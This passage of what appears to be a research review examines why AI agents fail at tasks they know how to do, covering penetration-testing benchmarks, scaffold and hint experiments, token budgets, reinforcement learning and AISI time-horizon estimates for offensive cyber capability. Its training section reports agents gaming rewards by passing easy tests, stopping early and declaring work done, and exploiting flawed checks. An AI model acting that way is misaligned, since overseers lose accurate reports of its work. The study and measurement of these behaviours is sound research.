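| 25 steps | 84% | almost 100% |
| 50 steps | 71% | 94% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 25% | 16% |

When errors build up, a model appears flawless on short puzzles and then fails abruptly on longer ones, as it would if it had reached the limit of its reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli found that their formula fitted accuracy well on most of eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, while one that assumed a constant error rate fitted poorly. Their formula fitted Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on ordinary addition only when the prompt forced the model to use a single method. A good fit shows that accuracy can collapse without a sudden loss of reasoning,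 but it doesn't prove that attention is the cause.

The older reading persists in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again describes a collapse of reasoning. But according to the paper, the collapse on the Tower of Hanoi comes when the puzzle becomes too large for the model to keep track of its state, which is the same weakness that the running sum exposed.

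Reasoning can also cause a failure of its own, in which the model repeats itself instead of answering. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that had to move 18 disks while the number of moves for each disk followed the Fibonacci sequence. This is impossible, because the sequence allows 6,764 moves in total and the puzzle needs at least 262,143. The model wrote that the problem was perhaps impossible, but it didn't give that as its answer and kept repeating that it might be missing a key insight.

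None of this would stop an agent from solving the Tower of Hanoi, because it could write and run a program. Shojaee and colleagues ruled out such tools to test the models' own reasoning. Sinha and colleagues point out a limit that matters more for practical work: many steps require judgement that is hard to program, and the agent still has to call the right tools reliably.

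## Experiments that change the agent's tools, hints and computing budget

To find out why agents fail, researchers keep the model the same, change one thing around it, such as its tools, and count how many failures disappear. Unless the change did the work for the model, those failures weren't caused by a lack of ability.

Some failures would disappear on a second run even if nothing changed, because agents rarely perform the same way twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on 45 hard programming tasks. When they reran the same agent unchanged, typically 13% of the tasks switched between pass and fail. These switches mostly cancel out in the total score, but anyone who looks only at the failures that a new tool "fixed" will credit the tool with some passes that were due to chance.

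### Better tools and supplied knowledge

Ji and colleagues, whose CTFKnow quiz had shown models struggling without answer options, also built an improved agent. They kept GPT-4-Turbo as the model and made two changes. The agent received relevant notes from past competitions as it worked, and it got a more responsive command line with better analysis tools. It solved 73 of the 100 tasks in InterCode-CTF, compared with 39 for the original agent. They also tested each change alone:

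| | Found the weakness | Solved the task | Found it but failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 48 | 39 | 9 |
| Better interface only | 76 | 59 | 17 |
| Retrieved notes only | 69 | 61 | 8 |
| Both | 82 | 73 | 9 |

The two changes together removed 34 of the 61 failures. But the agent still failed nine tasks after finding the weakness, the same number as before, so it improved mainly by finding more weaknesses. Its follow-through rate rose only from 81% to 89%.

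Adding the interface to the notes led the agent to find 13 more weaknesses and solve 12 more tasks, so the interface mostly helped it find weaknesses. Ji and colleagues conclude instead that the interface mainly helps the agent exploit a weakness it has already found. Adding the notes to the interface led to only six more discoveries but 14 more solutions.

The notes may have given GPT-4-Turbo knowledge it lacked, so the failures they removed could have come from ignorance. The interface is better evidence of unused ability, because it included no notes on attacks and still raised the score by 20 tasks. Part of that gain may have come from the agent working for longer, though. The original agent solved nothing after its fourth round of commands, while the new one could take 30 rounds and solved some tasks after more than 20. Each version also attempted each task only once.

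Some of the remaining failures depended on the model. When Ji and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1-preview in the same scaffold, it solved 11 of the 27 tasks that GPT-4-Turbo had failed. On the harder NYU set, the improved agent solved only 18 of 200 tasks, up from eight.

Giving an agent more tools doesn't always help. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared versions of one security agent with 115 tools and with 30, and found no consistent benefit from the larger set. Having too many tools also caused some failures. In *KaliBench* (2026), a test of security tool use, giving models information about the tools brought their overall scores closer together, but the models still differed substantially in how often they wrote an exactly correct command.

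### Failures of tool use and failures of planning

*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing systems to sort the failures into two types. In a tool-use failure, the agent describes the right approach but lacks the tool or gets the command wrong. In a planning failure, the agent has already used its tools successfully in the same run but goes wrong in deciding what to do next.

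| Failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| **Tool use** | **42%** |
| Missing tool or incorrect command | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| **Planning** | **58%** |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
| Committed too early to one approach | 16% |
| Explored too much or too little | 12% |
| Completed single steps but didn't connect them | 12% |

Both types of failure can be knowing-doing gaps, although some failures of the first type occur because the agent lacks the knowledge. The mix depends on the length of the task. Deng and colleagues attribute 68% of failures on web tasks that take one to three steps to tool use. On a simulated company network, where an attack takes five to ten steps, they attribute 79% of failures to planning.

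They then tested the diagnosis by changing the agents. Giving one system better tool documentation raised its score on the 104 web tasks from 27% to 38%. Deng and colleagues present this as confirmation, but it removed only about 15% of the failures, far short of 68%. Documentation is a modest fix, so a fuller test is more informative. Starting from GPT-5.2 with a plain command line, they added three kinds of help, one after another:

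| | Web tasks solved | Machines fully taken over, of 13 | Network computers taken over, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line only | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| Plus tool support | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| Plus planning support | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| Plus external memory | 85% | 12 | 4 |

On the network, tool support made no difference, while planning and memory doubled the result, but only from two computers to four. This fits the diagnosis. The web tasks fit it less well, because tool support removed only 30% of the failures, while planning and memory together removed another 37%. One run can contain both faults, so an agent that gets its command right may still fail for lack of a plan. Labeling such a run by its first visible fault would overstate what better tools can fix. The tool support also included reference material on attacks, so it supplied some knowledge as well as the means to use it.

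### Hints that supply a missing finding

A security task usually requires an agent to find a weakness and then exploit it. An agent that fails at the first stage never gets to attempt the second. In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the two stages separately on 70 test systems with publicly known weaknesses. The agent first had to identify the weakness by its number in the public catalogue. If it failed, the researchers told it the number and let it attempt the attack anyway.

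In 51 cases, an agent that had failed to identify the weakness exploited it successfully once it had the answer. These cases come from a comparison of five agents on 50 of the systems, or 250 attempts in all. Combining them with the other results of that comparison gives the full picture:

| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identified the weakness | 91 | 43 | 134 |
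| Researchers supplied it | 51 | 65 | 116 |
| Total | 142 | 108 | 250 |

The agents completed 57% of the 250 tasks with the hint and would have completed 91, or 36%, without it. In about a third of the 159 end-to-end failures, therefore, the agents could carry out the later stage once given the hint.

An end-to-end score is the right measure of what an agent will achieve alone, but a poor measure of each separate skill. It can also mislead forecasts, because a new model that gets better only at finding weaknesses may score much higher even though it is no better at exploiting them. An existing model's score could rise just as much if a person or an ordinary scanning program identified the weaknesses for it.

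Most of this hidden ability isn't a knowing-doing gap, since an agent that hasn't found the weakness has nothing to act on. The 43 failures in the top row are closer to one, because the agent identified the weakness itself and still couldn't exploit it. The follow-through rate in that row was 68%. But when Yu and colleagues also gave the agents reference material with worked examples, successful attacks rose from 142 to 188, so many of the failures probably came from missing know-how.

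The 51 may also be a little too high. An agent can understand a flaw without knowing its catalogue number, and this test would count that as a failure to find the flaw. The catalogue number is also a strong hint, because it may lead the model to recall a published attack.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested hints on more recent models, though stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, attacked 15 real web applications and eight simulated company networks. The most detailed hints raised its success rate from 16.1% to 33.0% on the web applications and from 31.7% to 46.3% on the networks.

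Finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty. Without hints, GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the web weaknesses that lay two interactions from the starting page, but only 11% of those that lay six away. Even with the most detailed web hints, GPT-5.5 failed two thirds of the time, and poor exploration can't explain those failures because the hints named both the vulnerable page and the type of weakness.

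Whether a hint helps depends on its content. *Sanzaru* (2026) tested teams of agents that had to work out a way of communicating, and gave them general principles at three levels of detail. None of these improved the success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026) tested hints for three recent OpenAI models on ten visual puzzles. Telling the models a puzzle's hidden rule helped substantially, while advice on how to represent the puzzle brought only a limited gain, so the extra text alone doesn't explain the improvement.

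One of the largest effects comes from *Memphis* (2026), a simulated job in which an agent has to get lamps made. A hint containing much of what another model had learned from attempting the job in the real world, including where to buy parts, raised the model Sol's average output from 1.0 lamps to 9.2. Without the hint, Sol failed partly because it made a bad decision about facts it already had. It rejected folding stands as too expensive because it compared their price with that of an electrical part instead of with its budget.

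### How success grows with the token budget

An agent may also fail because it runs out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, tested this with up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Every model had the same simple scaffold and far more tokens than such tests usually allow. When a conversation grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and continued.

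Security tasks benefited from additional tokens for longest. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. A model counted as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, so some may have been improving slowly.

The institute gave five models up to 100 million tokens to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and three were still improving at the end. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability early, while Claude Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

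On the other five benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget with their extended one. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column converts each gain to a common scale:

| | Usual and extended budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
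| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues describe the gain on Terminal-Bench as modest, but they raised its token budget by only 37%. Relative to the extra tokens, Terminal-Bench scores rose nearly as fast as mathematics scores, and all six models were still improving at the limit. The mathematics result is uncertain because it is based on 12 problems. HealthBench scores levelled off before the models had used up the usual budget.

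Extra tokens can't help an agent that has no new solutions to try. McFadyen and colleagues stopped an attempt when the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. In the runs where models were told whether each answer was correct, this rule ended about 99% of the unsolved attempts on SWE-Bench Pro. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of the unsolved attempts used up all their tokens, so some of them could plausibly have succeeded with a larger budget.

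An agent that reaches a limit may have failed for another reason. Most of Ji and colleagues' remaining failures on InterCode-CTF hit the 30-round cap, but the agent sometimes stopped trying after its first approach failed and wrote about other things, such as the significance of CTF competitions. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that a typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as a typical successful one.

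Besides extra tokens, the institute's study also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as solved if any answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. In both sets of security tests, the models learned when they had succeeded. This feedback is realistic for an attack that visibly works or fails, but an agent giving medical advice doesn't get it.

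In the study, newer models generally used large budgets to solve more tasks than older models did, so a low fixed budget can hide some of the progress between them. The institute's own trend measurements use a fixed token cap, so they can also miss some of this progress.

### Whether the scaffold does the agent's work

A richer scaffold might raise scores by handling steps the model would otherwise have to take itself. The model would then be no better at acting on its knowledge, but the test would no longer detect the gap.

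In *PentestChain* (Patel and colleagues, 2026), fixed rules carry out the attack by design, and a small model mostly labels and ranks. The system's successes are therefore almost no evidence of whether its model can act. Reference material with worked attacks, like that in Yu and colleagues' study, also does part of the model's job. A working command line and enough time to finish are different, because a human expert would need them too.

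If scaffolds generally did the model's work, the same model should score higher in a richer scaffold. Some comparisons suggest that it does. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. But few such comparisons include repeat runs, so most can't separate the scaffold's effect from chance.

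Liu and Han included repeat runs when they compared scaffolds. They tested Claude Code and OpenCode, two full products with special tools for searching and editing files, against mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. Switching scaffolds changed the outcome on 13% of the 45 hard tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. Switching models changed the outcome on 26%. On a larger set of tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models.

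In one exception, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it abandoned any response that hit the output limit. It did this in 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. In another, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. A scaffold can therefore cause or prevent failures, but its effect with one model doesn't reliably predict its effect with another.

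In other programming results, too, scaffolds now matter less than models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran three models in three scaffolds, and the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), reports scores ranging from 73.2% to 77.6% across scaffolds for "Claude Opus 4/4.5". That range overstates the scaffold's effect, because the lowest score is from the older Opus 4. The two scaffolds that ran Opus 4.5 differed by less than one percentage point.

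The objection is therefore weak for programming. Capable models do about as well with a bare command line as with richer scaffolds, so the scaffolds can't account for much of their performance.

The evidence from security tasks is less settled. GPT-5.2 solved 50% to 61% of Deng and colleagues' web tasks with each of four existing penetration-testing systems and 54% with a plain command line, so most of the specialised engineering added little or nothing. But with Deng and colleagues' own scaffold, the same model solved 85%, far more than chance would explain. They argue that better models make most scaffold features redundant, and cite a narrowing gap between systems. That gap narrowed only from 12 percentage points with GPT-4o to 9 with GPT-5.

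Their planning and memory support probably does some of the agent's work, since a human tester would keep track of findings and drop dead ends without help. The scores from 54% to 85% therefore measure the whole system, and only the first measures what GPT-5.2 does with ordinary tools. The whole system is what matters to a company that wants its network tested or fears an attack.

Still, a gap that engineers have closed from outside the model can reopen on tasks they did not prepare for. Deng and colleagues' agent took over 12 of the 13 machines in their benchmark, and the one it failed on used a custom protocol with no public documentation. In a live competition with 13 new machines, it took over all eight rated easy or medium and two of the three rated hard, but neither of the two at the highest level.

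## Experiments that train agents to act

Training changes the model itself, which better tools and hints do not, so training experiments can show whether practice helps agents that have the knowledge but choose badly.

### Why reading may not teach acting

Language models learn mostly from text, and people usually write a procedure down after they have got it to work. For example, a guide to repairing a server lists the steps that worked but rarely mentions the restarts that failed or the check that showed the first fix hadn't held. A model trained on such guides could explain repairs well but have seen few examples of what to do when a step goes wrong.

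This is only a hypothesis. A direct test would train one copy of a model on finished procedures and another on full records of the same jobs, including mistakes, and then compare the two copies on both what they explain and what they do. Nobody seems to have published that comparison for agents.

The indirect evidence is mixed. Schmied and colleagues found that Gemma2 2B, the smallest model in their button-pressing game, tended to press whichever button appeared most often in the history, even if its rewards were low. They suspect that training on text causes this copying. But the 27B version was also trained on text and mostly avoided copying, so that training can't be the whole explanation.

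### Learning from attempts and learning from experts

Reinforcement learning lets a model practise. One common version works like this:

1. **Attempt.** The model tries the same task several times, often eight. The runs differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. **Score.** A program checks the result of each run, for example by testing whether the repaired software works.
3. **Adjust.** Training makes the choices in better-than-average runs slightly more likely and the choices in worse-than-average runs slightly less likely.

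The size of the adjustment depends on how far a run's score lies from the average of its group:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose two of eight runs succeed and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight runs in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) calculates that this happens in 66% of groups when a model succeeds 5% of the time. Practice therefore helps most with tasks the model can already sometimes do.

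In imitation, also called supervised fine-tuning, an expert does the task and training makes the model more likely to write what the expert wrote. The expert is often a stronger model. Imitation guides the model at every step and can teach it things it has never managed by itself. But the expert's runs contain only the situations the expert got into, so a model that makes a mistake the expert didn't ends up in a situation the examples don't cover. Reinforcement learning makes the model practise in those situations.

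### Training on buttons and tic-tac-toe

Schmied and colleagues used both methods. In the button game, Gemma2 2B initially tried about 40% of the ten buttons. After 30,000 updates of reinforcement learning, that share had risen by 12 percentage points, which still left nearly half the buttons untried. Its exploration had fallen after the first 10,000 updates. When the researchers added a bonus for pressing an untried button, the share of buttons tried rose to about 70%.

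The same model also learned tic-tac-toe in 12,000 updates. Its average return against a player who moves at random rose from 0.15 to 0.75. A loss counts as −1, so 0.15 means that wins exceeded losses by 15% of games, not that the model won 15% of games, as the paper states. Against a near-perfect opponent, the average rose from −0.95 to 0, which is what a player who always draws would get. The model had a list of legal moves at every turn. Without the list, it reached only 0.45 against the random player after training.

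Imitation did better than reinforcement learning in the button game. A model trained on 32,000 games generated with the UCB rule did about as well as the rule itself, even when the examples contained only button presses and none of the calculations behind them. So a model can learn to act well without writing out any of the reasoning that the original experiment counted as knowledge. The result also fits the hypothesis about text, since these examples recorded every attempt. But few real jobs have a rule that can produce thousands of near-perfect examples.

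Schmied and colleagues say that reinforcement learning narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they didn't measure the gap again after training. They measured it in the untrained 27B model, while the training results are for the 2B and 9B versions. The trained models explored more and lost less reward. The 27B model's greedy presses were all failures to explore, so more exploration probably narrows that gap. Still, training could simply make a model press new buttons more often, especially if it gets a bonus for doing so, without making it rely more on its own scores.

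### Follow-through after training in *PaperGuide*

*PaperGuide* trained a model to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. It compared knowing and doing before and after training on a version of the button game, a task quite unlike the training, and found that the follow-through rate rose from 41.6% to 50.3%.

Reinforcement learning may not have caused the improvement, because the trained model had also gone through imitation and was compared with the original Qwen2.5-7B. Both models identified the best of three options in under 17% of steps, which is strangely low, since random guessing would do so about a third of the time. Something was therefore going badly wrong in most of their calculations.

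The paper-reading results do separate the two stages. Adding reinforcement learning after imitation barely changed the 7B model's accuracy, which went from 25.5% to 25.3% on one test and from 47.0% to 48.3% on the other. The change in how the agents searched was clearer. Compared with ordinary imitation, learning to draft a plan cut tool calls by 13.4%, and adding reinforcement learning brought the reduction to 31.3%. More runs also finished within the limit. The agents had become better at avoiding repetitive searches, but they understood the papers about as well as before.

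### The same model before and after

Several studies from 2026 trained general agents on ordinary terminal and programming tasks. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen3.5 model with 122 billion parameters, and Mehta and colleagues used Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) mainly used the much smaller Qwen3-8B. *SETA* (2026) trained both Qwen3-8B and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and *CodeMidas* (2026) built its training tasks from existing code. All scores below are out of 100.

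| | Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 43.8 | 49.4 | 64.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 | – | 82.0 |
| Mehta and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 1.4 | – | 12.1 |
| *CodeMidas* | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.7 | – | 72.2 |
| Yao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Average of four terminal tests | 5.7 | 12.5 | 19.4 |
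| *SETA*, Qwen3-8B (best runs) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.6 | – | 12 |
| *SETA*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | – | 43 |

Every score went up, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash's gain of 3 points is close to its margin of error of 2.5. Training helped most with tasks the models could almost do already. It removed 45% of Kimi's failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but only 11% on the far harder version 3.0. In Yang and colleagues' study, reinforcement learning raised the score on medium tasks from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%.

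Imitation can match reinforcement learning if there are enough examples. *SETA* cites an 8B model that scored 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after imitating more than 254,000 runs, about the same as the 12% that *SETA* reports for its own reinforcement learning.

Some of these gains are probably overstated. Yang and colleagues tested their model every ten training steps and reported the best result, which favours a lucky checkpoint. For most of the first 60 steps, the model scored between 55% and 57%. Their trained agent also took an average of 94 turns per task, three times as many as the agent trained only by imitation. In the cases they describe in detail, it had a limit of 500 turns against 100, so part of the improvement may come from being able to keep trying for longer. Mehta and colleagues ran their trained model only once per test, and they work at Surge AI, which built their training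 tasks.

### Whether practice adds knowledge

A higher score after training could mean that the model learned to use what it already knew, or that it learned something new. A knowledge test on the same tasks before and after training would help distinguish the two, but nobody seems to have published such a test for terminal agents. The available evidence comes from reading what the agents did.

Mehta and colleagues looked at DeepSWE, a test in which agents add new features to existing software. Before training, the median failed run already passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature, so the model knew how to build most of it. In failed runs, it typically dropped a requirement, tested only the cases its own code handled, broke something that used to work, or relied on an assumption it hadn't checked. The researchers conclude that training taught "a way of finishing work" and added little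 knowledge of the subject.

That conclusion is plausible, but the runs they read closely all came from tasks that the model failed before training and solved afterward, so the earlier run was bound to look worse. Some of these tasks would also have flipped from fail to pass by chance, as Liu and Han's repeated runs showed.

Yang and colleagues describe a case that looks much more like a gap between knowing and doing. The agent had to build an old version of POV-Ray, a graphics program, but the usual download site no longer had the files. The model trained by imitation kept retrying the dead address. Each attempt added an error page to its context, which overflowed 51 times, and the model lost 50 turns. In its closing report, it correctly explained the problem and named the remedy. After reinforcement learning, the model reached the same diagnosis, switched to a working copy of the site and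 finished in 65 turns. The two runs issued similar numbers of commands. However, the imitation-trained model may not have identified the remedy until it wrote its closing report, which weakens the case as evidence of the gap.

In the most systematic attempt, Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 note which of 60 skills, such as installing a package or running a test suite, appeared in an agent's runs on 589 tasks. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning stayed rare, and skills that had appeared together still did, with a correlation of 0.83. But the agent changed which skills it used for which task, and the correlation there was only 0.27. They conclude that imitation supplies skills and reinforcement learning mainly changes how the agent picks and combines them. Part of the per-task change may be noise, since an agent run twice on the same task would vary its approach even with no training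 in between.

They then tried to predict whether each run had succeeded. A program given only the agent's habits, such as repeating commands or checking its work, ranked a successful run above a failed one 74% of the time. A program given the skills and the type of task did so about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the list of skills records, for example, that the agent ran a test suite, but not whether it understood the output. Two agents could therefore have identical lists even if only one understood what it was doing.

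Missing knowledge limits what a model can gain from practice. Yao and colleagues trained a small model to imitate examples from either a narrow set or a varied set of the same size. The two versions scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the one trained on varied examples did much better after it. The model did worst without any imitation training.

Practice also does not reliably correct the habits it is meant to correct. *Endless Terminals* (2026) examined the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks that its best trained 8B model never solved. In 39% of them, the model got stuck repeating the same commands. Many other runs ended early with a wrong answer, often in fields such as bioinformatics where the model lacked knowledge.

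Training on a narrow task can still make up for much of what a model doesn't know. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning beat much larger models without that training, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 8 of 12 machine-learning tasks. But its score on each task was the best of 128 attempts, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do in a single unaided run.

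### How far the gains carry

An agent that improves only on its training tasks is of limited use to anyone who wants a server repaired. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment and tested them in four others. These are the changes in score for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Trained on | Gain in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
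|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Answering questions with a search engine | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting items in a game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household tasks | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Moving around a grid | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The gains were large in the environment where the agent trained and small in others. They carried over well to harder tasks in the same environment. For example, training only on easy shopping tasks raised the score on hard ones by 60 points. Gains in a different environment depended on what it had in common with the training environment. Training with a search engine added 18 points on the shopping tasks, which also require searching.

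Training on the grid cut the agent's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the agent came to depend on this list, which the shop doesn't provide. The tic-tac-toe player also did worse without its list of legal moves, so this may be a common way for training to go wrong.

Terminal agents seem to generalise better. Yao and colleagues trained one agent only on debugging and system tasks, and its score on a held-out set covering eight subjects rose from 32% to 49%. It also improved in subjects it hadn't practised, such as data tasks, where its score rose from 29% to 48%. Training on all eight subjects gave an overall score of 54%. Mehta and colleagues' model also improved in two scaffolds it had never trained with. On SWE-Marathon, where the work takes hours, it completed five of 20 projects, up from one.

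These results are consistent with the first set. A command line works the same way whatever the subject, so a terminal agent has the same actions available and gets the same kind of feedback when the task changes. Xi and colleagues changed the actions and feedback as well as the task, and they used small models. An agent that has learned to check its work at a command line may have to learn to do so again in a web browser.

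Training on a wider range of tasks helps agents. In *ML-Agent* (2025), agents trained on three, six and nine machine-learning tasks improved by about 3%, 6% and 16%, respectively, on tasks they hadn't seen. Xi and colleagues found that an agent trained in all five environments, one after another, performed about as well as one trained on a mixture, and mostly kept its earlier skills.

### Learning the task or learning the scoring

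Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even when the program that assigns the score is wrong. Yao and colleagues audited a public collection of about 15,000 training tasks and found at least one flaw in more than 60% of them, such as checks that a wrong solution could pass. Training on fewer than 30% of the tasks, chosen for quality, produced larger gains than the original researchers had reported with the full collection.

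Rewarding agents for passing sound tests can still teach them a bad habit. In an earlier experiment, Yao and colleagues gave agents partial credit for passing some of the tests. The agents' scores rose during training but fell on outside tests. They had learned to pass the easy tests, stop early and declare the job done. The tasks also had flaws, so partial credit may not have been the only cause. The problem largely went away when the model had first imitated a wider range of examples, perhaps because it could then do the tasks properly and had less to gain from stopping early.

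Yang and colleagues saw the opposite distortion. They rewarded agents for the number of checks passed, and in experiments with a smaller model the runs kept getting longer. Mehta and colleagues also gave partial credit, but an agent that broke any existing feature scored zero, so it couldn't earn credit for new features by breaking old ones.

Rewarding good habits directly doesn't guarantee better work either. Agents that check their results before finishing succeed more often, so Yao and colleagues tried a bonus for checking. The agents checked more but didn't succeed more often. A penalty for repeating commands did help. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that must gather information before they answer. Their rewards rose during training, but the steps they took to get information became no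 more useful, and sometimes less useful.

We can't always tell which of the two an agent has learned. In another case from Yang and colleagues, the agent had to write a single file that works in two programming languages. The models before and after reinforcement learning both wrote a correct file and tested it. The earlier model left a test program in the folder and failed, because the hidden check allowed only the one file. The trained model deleted the test program and passed. Deleting leftover files is good practice, but an agent would also learn to do it from thousands of hidden checks that inspect the final state of a machine. The outside benchmarks can't show which of the two it learned, because they use similar automatic checks.

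## Measurements of successive models on security tasks

Developers combine this kind of training with newer data and larger models, so each new release may both know more and act better, and evaluators measure the combined result. Scores on security tasks have risen very quickly, and the best models now complete tests that evaluators expected to remain difficult for much longer.

### How evaluators estimate a time horizon

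A time horizon counts skilled-human time, and the model itself may be faster or slower. Evaluators estimate it in four steps:

1. They collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them, or estimate the times.
2. They run the model on every task, usually several times.
3. They fit a curve to show how the success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

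METR, the non-profit evaluator that developed the method, fits an S-shaped curve of this form:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h / 4^(1/k). If the 50% horizon is 60 minutes, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes when k is 1 and 30 minutes when k is 2. Unlike the horizon formula for the running sum, this curve requires no assumption about the accuracy of single steps.

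To measure progress, evaluators take the best models at each date and fit an exponential curve to their horizons:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m / D)

D is the doubling time. Horizons grow 2.8-fold in a year if D is eight months and eightfold if D is four months.

### The AI Security Institute's estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates time horizons from self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on such tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

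In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when the first models trained to reason appeared. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends. When AISI published these figures in spring 2026, it couldn't tell whether the two models represented a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

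Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is almost five doublings, which would take about 23 months at the February rate. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, on every attempt, about seven months after Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of progress, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not the best security model of its time.

AISI limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a small fraction of what it allows on its cyber ranges. The cap keeps old and new results comparable, and without it the newest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. But the cap probably hides some of the newest models' progress, as the experiments with token budgets suggest.

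Even with the cap, the tasks are too short for the best models. Evaluators can locate a horizon only if the model starts to fail as tasks get longer, and AISI's longest task takes a human 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. The two models' horizons therefore have a very wide margin of error at the upper end. Six tasks are also a small sample, and a different six might have been much harder.

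The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest, and it has few measured times for the six longest. If all the estimates were wrong by the same factor, the doubling time wouldn't change, since every model's horizon would shift together. An error in the long tasks alone would matter more, because only the newest models' horizons depend on them. Overestimating how long those tasks take people would make progress look faster than it was.

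The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gives doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so a single lucky result can't explain the drop from eight months. This check doesn't correct for errors in the human times, which would affect every model's results.

### Doubling times for security and software

METR's own estimates cover mostly software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. AISI had calculated 4.2 months from METR's earlier results, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

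In mid-2025, an independent researcher applied METR's method to five sets of offensive security tasks and found a doubling time of about five months. The tasks ranged from half-second commands to a puzzle that took the fastest competition team 25 hours, and the models dated from 2019 to 2025.

| | Tasks | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Security | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
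| Independent researcher, mid-2025 | Offensive security | 50% | About 5 months | 5-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | Security | 80% | 4.7 months | 6-fold |
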